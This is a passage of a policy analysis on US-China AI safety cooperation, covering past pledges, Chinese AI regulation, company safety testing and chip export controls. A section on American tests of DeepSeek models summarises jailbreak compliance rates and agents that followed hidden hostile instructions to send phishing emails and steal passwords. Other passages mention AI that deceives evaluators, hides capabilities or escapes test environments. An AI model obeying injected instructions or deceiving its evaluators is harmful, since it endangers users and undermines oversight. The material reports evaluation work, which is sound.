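The Chinese complaint is that Americans use talk of safety as a cover for holding China back. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes a moderate version of it. Before the May summit, Xiao warned in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) that safety cooperation becomes politically difficult if Washington treats every Chinese advance as an American loss.

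In September, Xiao (2026) criticised both governments in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Washington says it wants to discuss shared risks, but it also treats China's frontier AI as a strategic threat and is expanding sanctions and export controls. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused Americans of double standards and "AI hegemonism". Beijing calls for serious technical talks but has not publicly said what it wants from them. Xiao asks governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue.

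The complaint about timing has some basis. In May 2025, the day after the two countries announced a trade truce in Geneva, the US Commerce Department warned companies that using certain Huawei chips could break American export rules. Beijing said this undermined the truce. Within weeks, Trump accused China of violating the truce too, because Chinese exports of rare earth minerals had not recovered as his officials had expected.

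Export controls are weak evidence that American concern about safety is insincere, because a government that sincerely feared what AI could do would probably also want to keep chips from its rival. The controls are more relevant to whether Washington would exploit the talks. A Chinese official who explains which tests a laboratory failed has reason to wonder whether Washington will use that information in its next round of sanctions.

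### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

The best-documented test of both cases is a promise not to steal business secrets. According to *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, the pressure on Beijing began in February 2013, when the company's own investigators traced years of theft from businesses to a unit of the Chinese army. Beijing denied it. In May 2014, the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers, the first time it had charged a foreign state's personnel over commercial hacking. In April 2015, President Obama authorised sanctions against hackers and those who profit from hacking. By September, when Xi was about to visit Washington, newspapers were reporting that Obama's officials had prepared sanctions on Chinese companies.

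The two presidents announced a deal on 25 September, and the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) gives its wording. Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and similar business information, to give companies or industries a competitive edge. Each country also agreed to answer the other's requests for help with investigations. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how well this was working, and there would be a hotline for disputes. The *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has the same text, so the two governments at least agreed on what they had promised.

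The wording did not cover spying for military or political purposes, which both countries do, and a government could say that it had not "knowingly" supported a particular group of hackers. In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama recalled Xi saying that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. Obama also said that the United States did not spy for commercial gain, so by his account only China had anything to give up. He promised to watch whether actions followed the words.

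Intrusions by groups with suspected ties to China fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FireEye counts reported in Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. FireEye studied 72 groups that it believed were based in China or worked in its interests, and found 262 successful break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), security executives and government advisers said that China appeared to be keeping its word.

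But nearly half of that fall came before July 2015, two months before the deal. FireEye attributed the decline to several causes that had little to do with the pledge. Xi was reorganising the army's hackers under central control, and his campaign against corruption discouraged them from using state resources for private jobs. Public exposure had made theft more embarrassing, and the indictments and threats of sanctions had made it riskier. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that John Carlin, who had overseen such cases at the Justice Department, emphasised the indictments.

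Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, added explanations that FireEye had not considered. The hackers might have become better at hiding or choosier about their targets, and companies might have improved their defences. He also pointed out that showing the pledge had worked would require evidence about whether the stolen information was helping Chinese companies compete, not just a fall in hacking.

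Such evidence is hard to get. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group took files on navigation software from an American technology firm. Both airline suppliers and missile designers can use such software, so an outsider who sees only the theft can't tell which will receive the files.

By 2018, American officials had concluded that China was breaking the deal. In November, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency told Reuters that China was "well beyond the bounds" of it, although he said that attacks had fallen dramatically since 2015. A month later, the US government charged two men whom it linked to Chinese intelligence, and Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said that their alleged hacking broke China's promise (Justice Department, *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges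 Against Chinese Hackers*). China had made similar pledges to other countries, and SecurityWeek reported that Britain accused China of breaking its pledge to them. In The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h* (2018), researchers in Australia, the United States and Germany had concluded that China was breaking its pledges to all three of those countries.

Others read the terms more strictly. The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* found "fairly limited evidence" of intrusions since 2015 that plainly broke the terms, because so many targets had some value for national security. Austin (2026) similarly says an Australian report on espionage pays too little attention to whether states want military secrets or purely civilian ones. Segal, in *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?*, accepted that hacking had fallen after the deal, but thought Beijing had since adapted its methods.

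The fall in intrusions is poor evidence that China was sincere, because China would also have hacked less for a while if it disliked the pledge but feared sanctions. The episode is better evidence that Beijing changes its behaviour when others can detect and punish it. This matters for the second meaning of good faith, the intent to keep promises, because a government may keep a promise only while it expects to be punished for breaking it. The episode also suggests that a pledge whose terms depend on intent will lead to a dispute over intent, even when both sides have agreed to the same wording.

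### Other promises from the same day, and two from elsewhere

The presidents made many other commitments during Xi's visit. Here are some of them and what happened afterwards:

| Commitment, September 2015 | Made by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Near-complete bans on the ivory trade | Both | The US tightened its rules in 2016, and China closed its legal domestic market at the end of 2017 |
| A national carbon market | China | Trading began in 2021, four years later than planned |
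| No intention to militarise the Spratly Islands | China | China later put missiles there |
| Reform of voting shares at the International Monetary Fund | US | Congress approved it in December 2015 |
| Encouraging exports of civilian high technology to China | US | Later administrations restricted them heavily |
| Full implementation of the Iran nuclear deal | Both | The US withdrew in 2018 |

Two of these rows show how much depends on the wording. Xi said only that China did not "intend" to militarise the Spratlys, a group of disputed islands in the South China Sea. The remark surprised American officials, who immediately tried to build on it, but the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* described its meaning as unclear. Beijing later called its deployments defensive. The American promise on technology was also vague. It covered civilian users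 and uses, and officials can say that China's army benefits from supposedly civilian chips. Each government can defend its own conduct with an argument it would probably reject from the other.

The US withdrawal from the Iran deal is harder to explain away. China had helped negotiate the deal, and both presidents had endorsed it in front of the press. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits when Trump withdrew in May 2018, calling the deal a bad one. Washington then penalised Chinese companies for buying Iranian oil. Similarly, the White House's *The United States and China Issue Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015) presented the Paris agreement as a common vision, but Trump pulled out, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump pulled out again.

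The Obama administration may have made these promises sincerely, but that is little comfort to Beijing, because an American commitment on AI could lapse at the next election. Whether a promise will last is a bigger problem than whether the people who made it were sincere, and the problem is worst for agreements that a president makes without Congress.

China's record on CFC-11 raises a different difficulty. CFC-11 is an ozone-damaging gas that was once common in foam insulation. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required countries to stop producing it by 2010. In 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that emissions had been rising for several years. Campaigners then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using it. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60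 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

Chinese officials questioned how large the problem was, but they inspected factories and tightened enforcement. By 2019, emissions from the region had fallen back to about their earlier level. No public evidence shows that Beijing ordered or approved the production, and it is more likely that small firms were breaking Chinese law to save money. A promise can therefore fail because a government doesn't control, or doesn't check, what happens on its own territory. Outsiders could correct this failure because the gas drifted to monitoring stations abroad, but AI training leaves no trace that is as easy to sample.

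### Why these cases don't add up to a rate

Any estimate of how often China or the United States keeps its promises would mostly reflect who chose the cases. De la Bruyère and Picarsic choose Westinghouse and North Korea. A Chinese writer would choose the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement, and someone who wanted an optimistic answer could start with ivory and the IMF.

Even a fair sample of this size would give only a very rough estimate of how often a government keeps its promises. If a researcher picked eight of its promises at random and found that it had kept five, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 24 to 91 per cent.

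A random sample would also need a complete list of promises, and nobody has agreed what belongs on it. The Chinese list from the 2015 visit alone has at least 49 numbered items, many containing several promises, on subjects ranging from carbon emissions to a year of tourism. Some are so vague that no one could break them. Undetected breaches, such as secret thefts, would count as promises kept. Rosenstein said that more than 90 per cent of the Justice Department's economic espionage cases over seven years involved China, but that figure doesn't measure the share of its promises that Beijing broke.

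The bigger problem is that none of these promises was much like a promise to restrain frontier AI. Closing an ivory market costs a large economy almost nothing. If leaders came to believe that the winner of the AI race would dominate the loser, they would be far more tempted to cheat than in any of these cases. The record is more useful for showing how promises fail through vague terms, weak enforcement at home or a change of president, since negotiators can try to guard against each.

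### Can interests replace trust?

Sheehan thinks this argument over trustworthiness is largely beside the point, because trust between the two powers is "both unrealistic and unnecessary". He wants talks to build confidence in the other side's understanding of AI and its risks. American officials could combine this with a hard look at China's interests to predict what Beijing will do. Under his plan for "AI safety in parallel", binding agreements would be a bonus. He adds that without any contact, each country's leaders will assume that the other country is recklessly ignoring safety.

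The cyber pledge and the CFC-11 case fit this approach fairly well. Beijing had its own reasons to rein in its hackers, and no obvious interest in protecting small firms that broke Chinese law. Outsiders who studied those interests could have predicted some of Beijing's behaviour without deciding whether it was acting honestly.

Each side can also look at how well the other's representatives understand a risk. An expert who has spent two years testing whether models can escape human control can answer detailed questions that an official reading from a brief can't. This helps to show sincere concern, the first meaning of good faith, because it distinguishes a government that takes a risk seriously from one that only makes speeches about it. It is much less useful for detecting exploitation, because a government that wanted to learn how to weaponise a dangerous capability would send people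 who understood it just as well. To guard against exploitation, the two countries would have to rely on the choice of topics, as Sheehan does when he recommends sharing methods that improve safety far more than capability.

Interests are also an uncertain guide to how either government will act. China has an interest in avoiding an AI disaster, but its leaders may also see an interest in catching up with the United States first. Washington has the same interest in avoiding a disaster, but it may also see an interest in keeping its lead. An outside analyst can identify both interests and still not know which one a government would prioritize in a crisis, and that may change with its leadership.

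How much good faith is still needed depends on the type of cooperation. If each country adopts its own safeguards, neither has to believe the other's promises, because each would want its own safeguards anyway. Exchanging test methods requires some confidence that the other side won't misuse them, and warnings about incidents require more trust. If one government tells another that an AI agent has escaped by accident and is attacking the other's power grid, the government receiving the warning has to decide, perhaps within minutes, whether to believe it. Analyzing the sender's interests helps little here, since a government that had launched the attack deliberately would have good reason to send the same message.

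Sheehan admits that his approach might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops. If each country needed the other to stop training a dangerous model, neither could tell from the other's expertise or interests whether the training had stopped.

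## Domestic politics, regulation and companies in both countries

Whether a government puts AI safety or speed first depends partly on who can pressure it at home. China has regulators who already vet AI models, but also officials who want AI in every industry and companies that need cash. The United States has a president who opposes binding rules, AI companies that say they would like to slow down together, and a public that mostly favours regulation.

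### What Chinese regulators check

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, handles most AI regulation in China. Before a company offers a chatbot to the public, it runs a set of tests, files the results with the CAC and gives officials accounts so that they can try the model. Sheehan said in *China's Mythos Moment*, a ChinaTalk podcast, that companies have not usually had to hand over the model's weights. In 2023, when approvals worked like licences, companies held models back for three to six months. The system has since become more like registration, which takes up a lot of staff time but rarely stops a release.

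Most of the tests concern a model's output. A 2024 technical standard from TC260, the committee that writes most of China's AI standards, lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and breaches of personal rights. Developers have to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, put at least 1,000 of them to the model and get acceptable answers to 90 per cent. The model also has to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it ought to answer. The last requirement stops developers from passing by making the model avoid politics altogether. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of this approach are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

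Other rules deal with how people use AI. Since September 2025, services have had to put a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden marker in the file, which social media platforms check for. A regulation on companion chatbots took effect in July 2026. It bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for children under 14, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* in AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the research group Concordia AI. The final version dropped or softened several other requirements, but companies still responded to it. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents before it took effect.

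China's rules on AI agents are at an earlier stage. AI Safety in China reports that several agencies issued warnings and TC260 set up a working group on AI safety after OpenClaw, an agent that can browse the web and use databases without supervision, became popular in China. A major standards body then described 11 threats from agents in a 90-page report and proposed eight new standards.

China's binding rules address catastrophic risks much less. According to Sheehan, the tests that companies must pass before release do not cover hacking. The tests apply only to services offered to the public, so a developer could use a dangerous model internally without filing anything. The revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI, but AI Safety in China found no new duties in it. China has no general AI law, although three groups of legal scholars have drafted one.

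Chinese officials have at least described the dangers. TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and has revised it twice. The 2025 version covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, AI that copies itself beyond human control, and misuse of open-weight models. The latest version adds models that deceive their evaluators or hide what they can do. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the original a "toolbox" rather than hard law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) agrees that it is not binding, but thinks it could preview future standards and perhaps regulations.

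Two recent steps suggest that Beijing is moving in that direction. The CAC made the developer MiniMax add safeguards against writing malicious code, and Sheehan expects the regulator to add hacking tests to the existing filing. Then, in October 2026, two ministries proposed export controls on AI, summarised in Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. The draft would ban exports of AI that is very good at running malicious code, escaping from test environments or replicating itself. Companies would need a licence to export a frontier model if it had at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train or ranked in the top ten on a leaderboard.

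These would be binding rules tied to what a model can do, which China's AI regulation has mostly lacked. But they would apply only to exports, so a Chinese company could still use the banned systems in China. Colville also notes that the ministries plan to issue some licences automatically, which could make the controls largely a formality. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* doesn't expect the controls to end the release of open weights.

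### What Chinese developers test, and who pays for research

Chinese companies publish little about the safety of particular models. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that 31 of these models had published model-specific safety results, only nine of them by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had published tests of a frontier text model for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control.

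The 3.6 per cent figure makes the industry look worse than a count of companies would, since one company can release dozens of minor models. SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for American developers, and some Chinese companies may test in private. Concordia AI counted companies instead and found that five of the ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results alongside at least one release in the past year. That is a low standard, because one result for one model was enough to meet it.

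There are some signs of change. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). ByteDance has set up a safety department. In early 2026, Concordia found in its own testing that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control was not.

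Chinese researchers are also writing more about frontier risks. Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) cites a 2026 Concordia report which found that monthly output of papers rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives the underlying counts as about 36 and 57 papers. If these are totals for single months, the true growth could be anywhere from about 4 to 140 per cent because of random variation alone. The increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and a count of papers doesn't measure whether developers use the results.

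Lack of money constrains AI safety work in China more than ideology does, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States, and little of the Chinese money goes to causes the state has not approved. Foreign nonprofits have to register with the authorities or work through an approved Chinese partner. ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, while independent safety groups in China have almost no funding.

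The state pays for most of China's AI safety research and influences what it covers. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, writes about a tenth of the papers in Concordia's database and also builds its own models. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs TC260's AI safety working group, which gives safety researchers a direct route to regulators that many American researchers would envy. But because the state funds most of the research, few people outside it could build a career on warning that the government is moving too fast.

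### The American tests of DeepSeek

The best-known evidence about Chinese safeguards comes from tests by CAISI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4.

One test used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request that bypasses a model's safety training. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. A second test ran agents on the models and hid hostile instructions in the material the agents were working on. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on American frontier models, and some of the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails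 or stole passwords in the simulation.

The comparison may have been somewhat uneven. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* says that CAISI ran the weights on its own machines instead of using the companies' services. CAISI could do that for DeepSeek and gpt-oss, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4. It probably tested those two through their makers' services, which may add filters that DeepSeek's weights lack. But criminals can also download DeepSeek's weights, so testing the weights directly is the right way to find out what an open-weight release makes possible. It is a poorer guide to how careful DeepSeek is with its own app.

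CAISI also has a political role. In his AI plan, President Trump told it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". In the same evaluation, CAISI counted how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, which has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The models it tested are now old, so the results don't describe DeepSeek's current ones.

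Chinese testers have found similar problems, which makes the American results more credible. Shanghai AI Lab evaluated 18 language models in July 2025 and found biological and chemical risks in most of them, according to the Foreign Affairs essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026). A state-linked Chinese think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, AI Safety in China reports.

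### Is Beijing pursuing superintelligence?

Beijing's published AI policy is mostly about using AI in the economy, whereas much of the American case for racing assumes that China's government is trying to build superintelligence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, the government increasingly treated AI as a source of economic growth, encouraged its wider use and tried to reduce dependence on foreign technology. That August, the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan with targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of smart devices and agents by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

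The companies are more ambitious. Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence, has also promised models of five to ten trillion parameters. A co-founder of Z.ai said that China would match Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its skill at hacking, before the end of 2026. Official language can sound as ambitious in translation. In April 2023, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators can render this as "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", which suggest very different policies.

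At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi spoke of AI "loss of control", the first time he is known to have done so. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* doubted whether he meant what Western safety researchers mean by the phrase. If he did, the remark would show that he is concerned about the danger and believes very powerful AI is coming. The think tank that tested coding models ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considers the risk unlikely in the near term. A government expecting superintelligence within a few years would probably rank it higher.

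China's central government seems to prioritise AI adoption and self-reliance, while some leading companies want to reach the frontier and the government lets them try. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry building around a shortage of compute. If Beijing moved scarce chips from commercial services to one national project, that would be strong evidence that its aims had changed. But it could do this quickly, using researchers and data centres it already has. Even now, Chinese companies could build something dangerous without any official plan for superintelligence.

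### How a national promise could weaken on the way down

If Beijing promised to restrain frontier models, local officials would have to help carry this out. Companies submit their filings first to provincial internet regulators, which pass them to the national Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Provincial and city governments also compete to attract AI companies, and economic growth helps their officials' careers. An official who reported a dangerous model could therefore damage a company that the local government had helped fund.

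Chinese AI companies have their own reasons to release models quickly. Colville explains in *China's "Digital Sovereignty" Push Against US Tech; Anthropic's Safety Trap; Kimi-K3 Kerfuffle* that models are expensive to build and competition keeps prices low. Local governments offer money and cheap rent, but many are deep in debt, so companies are selling shares in Hong Kong instead. Z.ai and MiniMax have already listed there. Moonshot is preparing to do the same, which gives it a reason not to delay its best model.

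This weakness also let small foam makers keep using a banned gas, but AI should be easier to police because about ten developers matter most and Beijing can be very hard on companies. In 2020 and 2021 it stopped the share listing of Jack Ma's Ant Group, punished the ride-hailing company Didi and shut down most for-profit tutoring. Local interests are most likely to win when the central government cares only mildly about a rule or gives conflicting orders, such as to be safe and to catch up.

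Beijing may also not want outsiders to know about failures. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that regulations from 2025 require companies to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American federal law doesn't generally require public disclosure either. Z.ai has removed its public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found and says it will report future findings through state databases.

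### "China will win" as an argument in Washington

American opponents of regulation often say that rules would hand the AI race to China. Trump similarly argued in his December 2025 order against state AI laws that companies needed freedom from burdensome regulation to win a race against adversaries. This argument doesn't always succeed. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, and California later passed a law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans.

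People in Washington told Qian that stricter export controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with slowing down. But the same reasoning also supports speeding up American AI, including by using AI to improve AI, and since nobody has said how large a lead would be enough, slowing down can always be postponed. Qian also finds that many claims about Chinese strength are based on ambitions rather than achievements, or on a few striking examples rather than the whole industry.

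China's AI companies grew rapidly under the world's most detailed AI rules, which is evidence against the simplest form of the argument that regulation holds back a country's AI industry. But those rules mostly cover content, so China's experience shows only that a country can require tests and labels without losing its industry. Limits on training frontier models could still do harm.

The sudden improvement in AI hacking in 2026 changed some minds in the White House. Julian Gewirtz, a former China director at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Trump officials who had mocked AI safety took it more seriously after Mythos. The administration then had Anthropic's Claude Fable taken offline, and Sheehan says that from April to July nobody seemed sure which agency was in charge. In June, while officials were still debating how Anthropic should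 release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, China's GLM-5.2 appeared and impressed Silicon Valley, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Anyone who favoured delay now had to say what China would do in the meantime.

Trump still opposed binding rules. Axios reported in September 2026 that he had called a "strong and smart" president the only guardrail AI needs. On 29 September, the Associated Press reported that he had promised never to "stifle" AI. The same day, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. His government uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and that no court could enforce it, though Trump called it "morally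 binding".

The accord does little to help Washington make promises to Beijing, because a company could leave it without breaking the law. It could still be useful if the auditors are independent and publish enough for outsiders to judge the companies. For now, American officials have skilled testers but no clear law for stopping a dangerous release, while Chinese officials have a filing system that can delay a public launch but doesn't yet require the most important tests.

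### The calls for pacing, and who is pressing whom

Two weeks before the accord, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it.

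Amodei also wants democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they have time to slow down. This may look like a compromise between safety and security to Washington, but to Beijing it looks like a request for China to cooperate while the United States tries to keep it behind. China Daily called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, who leads Trivium's research on technology policy, thinks China takes AI risks seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

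Employees of AI companies addressed the subject in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Anthropic and OpenAI are under pressure from staff who reportedly fear that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. Staff can influence their employer in ways that a foreign government can't, but they can't promise that a competitor will slow down too.

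Thorbecke wrote in her September column that American executives blame China for the race, although the fiercest pressure since ChatGPT has come from one another. She offered this as an impression, but the likely effect of a delay supports it. If OpenAI delayed a model by three months, Anthropic or Google would be much more likely to overtake it than DeepSeek, which has further to catch up. Proposals from within the companies also suggest that pressure from one another matters most. OpenAI's chief scientist called in September for voluntary slowdowns until there were "shared safety bars", and Amodei's second step is coordination within the industry.

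Chinese competition is stronger in cheap and open models. Trivium says that about 70 per cent of the derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, now build on Chinese ones. Thorbecke's claim holds for the current pace of frontier releases, but China would matter much more in a long pause. The American companies could probably slow down together for a few months without losing their lead, if antitrust law allowed them to coordinate. A pause of a year or more would need Chinese developers to slow down as well.

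Chinese engineers feel similar pressures. In September, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote that if he stopped working, other companies would build the same systems anyway and his career would still end. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* reports that his post went viral and drew mostly supportive comments. Liu also wrote that he stays at DeepSeek because he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make advanced AI available to everyone, and he compared Anthropic's possible control of it to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Engineers who share this view have a moral reason to race as well as a commercial one.

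### What the public wants

Americans are more cautious about AI than their president's statements suggest. In April and May 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, surveyed about 3,100 American adults. When asked to choose, 80 per cent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9 per cent preferred developing AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

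The Chinese public seems more enthusiastic about AI than the American public. In 2024 Ipsos surveyed 23,685 adults online in 32 countries and asked whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83 per cent agreed, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Ipsos warns that its Chinese sample is more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. Some Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that the government promotes.

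These surveys used different questions, and neither covered a US-China deal. Someone can like AI products and still want strict limits on frontier models. Both surveys came before the agent break-ins of 2026. They suggest that an American president could defend a safety agreement to voters, although support for rules in general might fall if opponents called a particular rule a concession to China. Public enthusiasm for AI gives China's leaders little reason to slow down, but they would not face a competitive election if they did.

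### Changes that would make a deal easier or harder

The most useful change in China would be for the CAC to require companies to test models for hacking, biological weapons and loss-of-control risks before release, and to test powerful models they use only internally. Chinese officials would then know more about their own industry's risks and have results to compare with American ones. More independent funding for safety research would also help, because outside researchers could find problems that companies and local officials would rather ignore.

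In the United States, the equivalent would be a law that let a federal agency test frontier models and delay dangerous ones. A president could then make promises to Beijing about American companies and have the means to keep them. Such a law would also be harder for the next president to drop than a voluntary accord. If Congress instead blocked state rules without replacing them, Washington would have less to offer Beijing.

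Several other developments would leave less room for agreement. Chinese developers could become less willing to delay a model if they listed their shares. If Beijing started a national project to build superintelligence, it would vindicate the Americans who already believe one exists. And if AI began to speed up its own development dramatically, American companies that now say they want to slow down might be unwilling to give up even a few months.

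A serious AI accident could make cooperation more or less likely. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could persuade Beijing to rethink open-weight releases, but she expects Beijing to withhold information about it, as it did over COVID-19. If a Chinese AI agent shut down a foreign hospital network and Beijing hid the cause, American opponents of cooperation would have their strongest argument yet. A prompt, detailed warning would be somewhat embarrassing for Beijing, which would give Americans reason to take it seriously.

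## How chip controls, spying and retaliation affect cooperation

Export controls, which are legal limits on selling or giving access to goods and technology abroad, are the United States' main tool for slowing Chinese AI. China responds with its own controls, especially on minerals. Since 2022, the United States has repeatedly restricted something, Chinese companies have found another way to get it, the United States has closed that route, and China has often retaliated.

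| When | American step | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced AI chips and the machines that make them | Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made versions that stayed just under the limits |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, which also covered Chinese-owned companies abroad | Chinese companies rented chips in Southeast Asian data centres |
| December 2024 | Controls on the fast memory in AI chips, and 140 more names on a trade blacklist | China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
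| September 2025 | Blacklist extended to companies at least half owned by listed ones | China widened its controls on rare earths, then both sides suspended their measures |
| June 2026 | More Chinese companies on a Pentagon blacklist | China stopped exports of goods with military uses to ten American companies |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting American chips to Chinese companies anywhere | China threatened countermeasures but kept its mineral ban on hold |

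The effect of the early US chip controls depended on how they defined an advanced chip. The 2022 rules set the limit partly by how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia could sell China chips with slower connections. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the Commerce Department switched in 2023 to performance density, which is roughly a chip's computing power divided by its area.

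Chinese companies then got around the chip controls by renting computing power abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says the 2023 rules barred exports of chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but didn't specify whether that included renting out the chips' computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of AI chips. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

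In the best-documented smuggling case, brought in March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that Huang admitted in December, after 11 hours of questioning in Congress, that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Huang still maintains that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them.

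### The H200

The US has also loosened its controls. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful chip now two generations behind the company's best. Officials hoped that controlled sales would slow China's effort to develop its own chips while preserving the American lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the strict conditions on these exports: China could receive no more than half as many chips as American customers bought, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the US government took a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the country. By the end of May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies.

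Few H200s seem to have reached mainland China. Beijing issued import licences case by case and did not let in the first small deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, until August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) also reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. In November around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China in the quarter to 25 October from the chip family that includes the H200. It then announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these chips.

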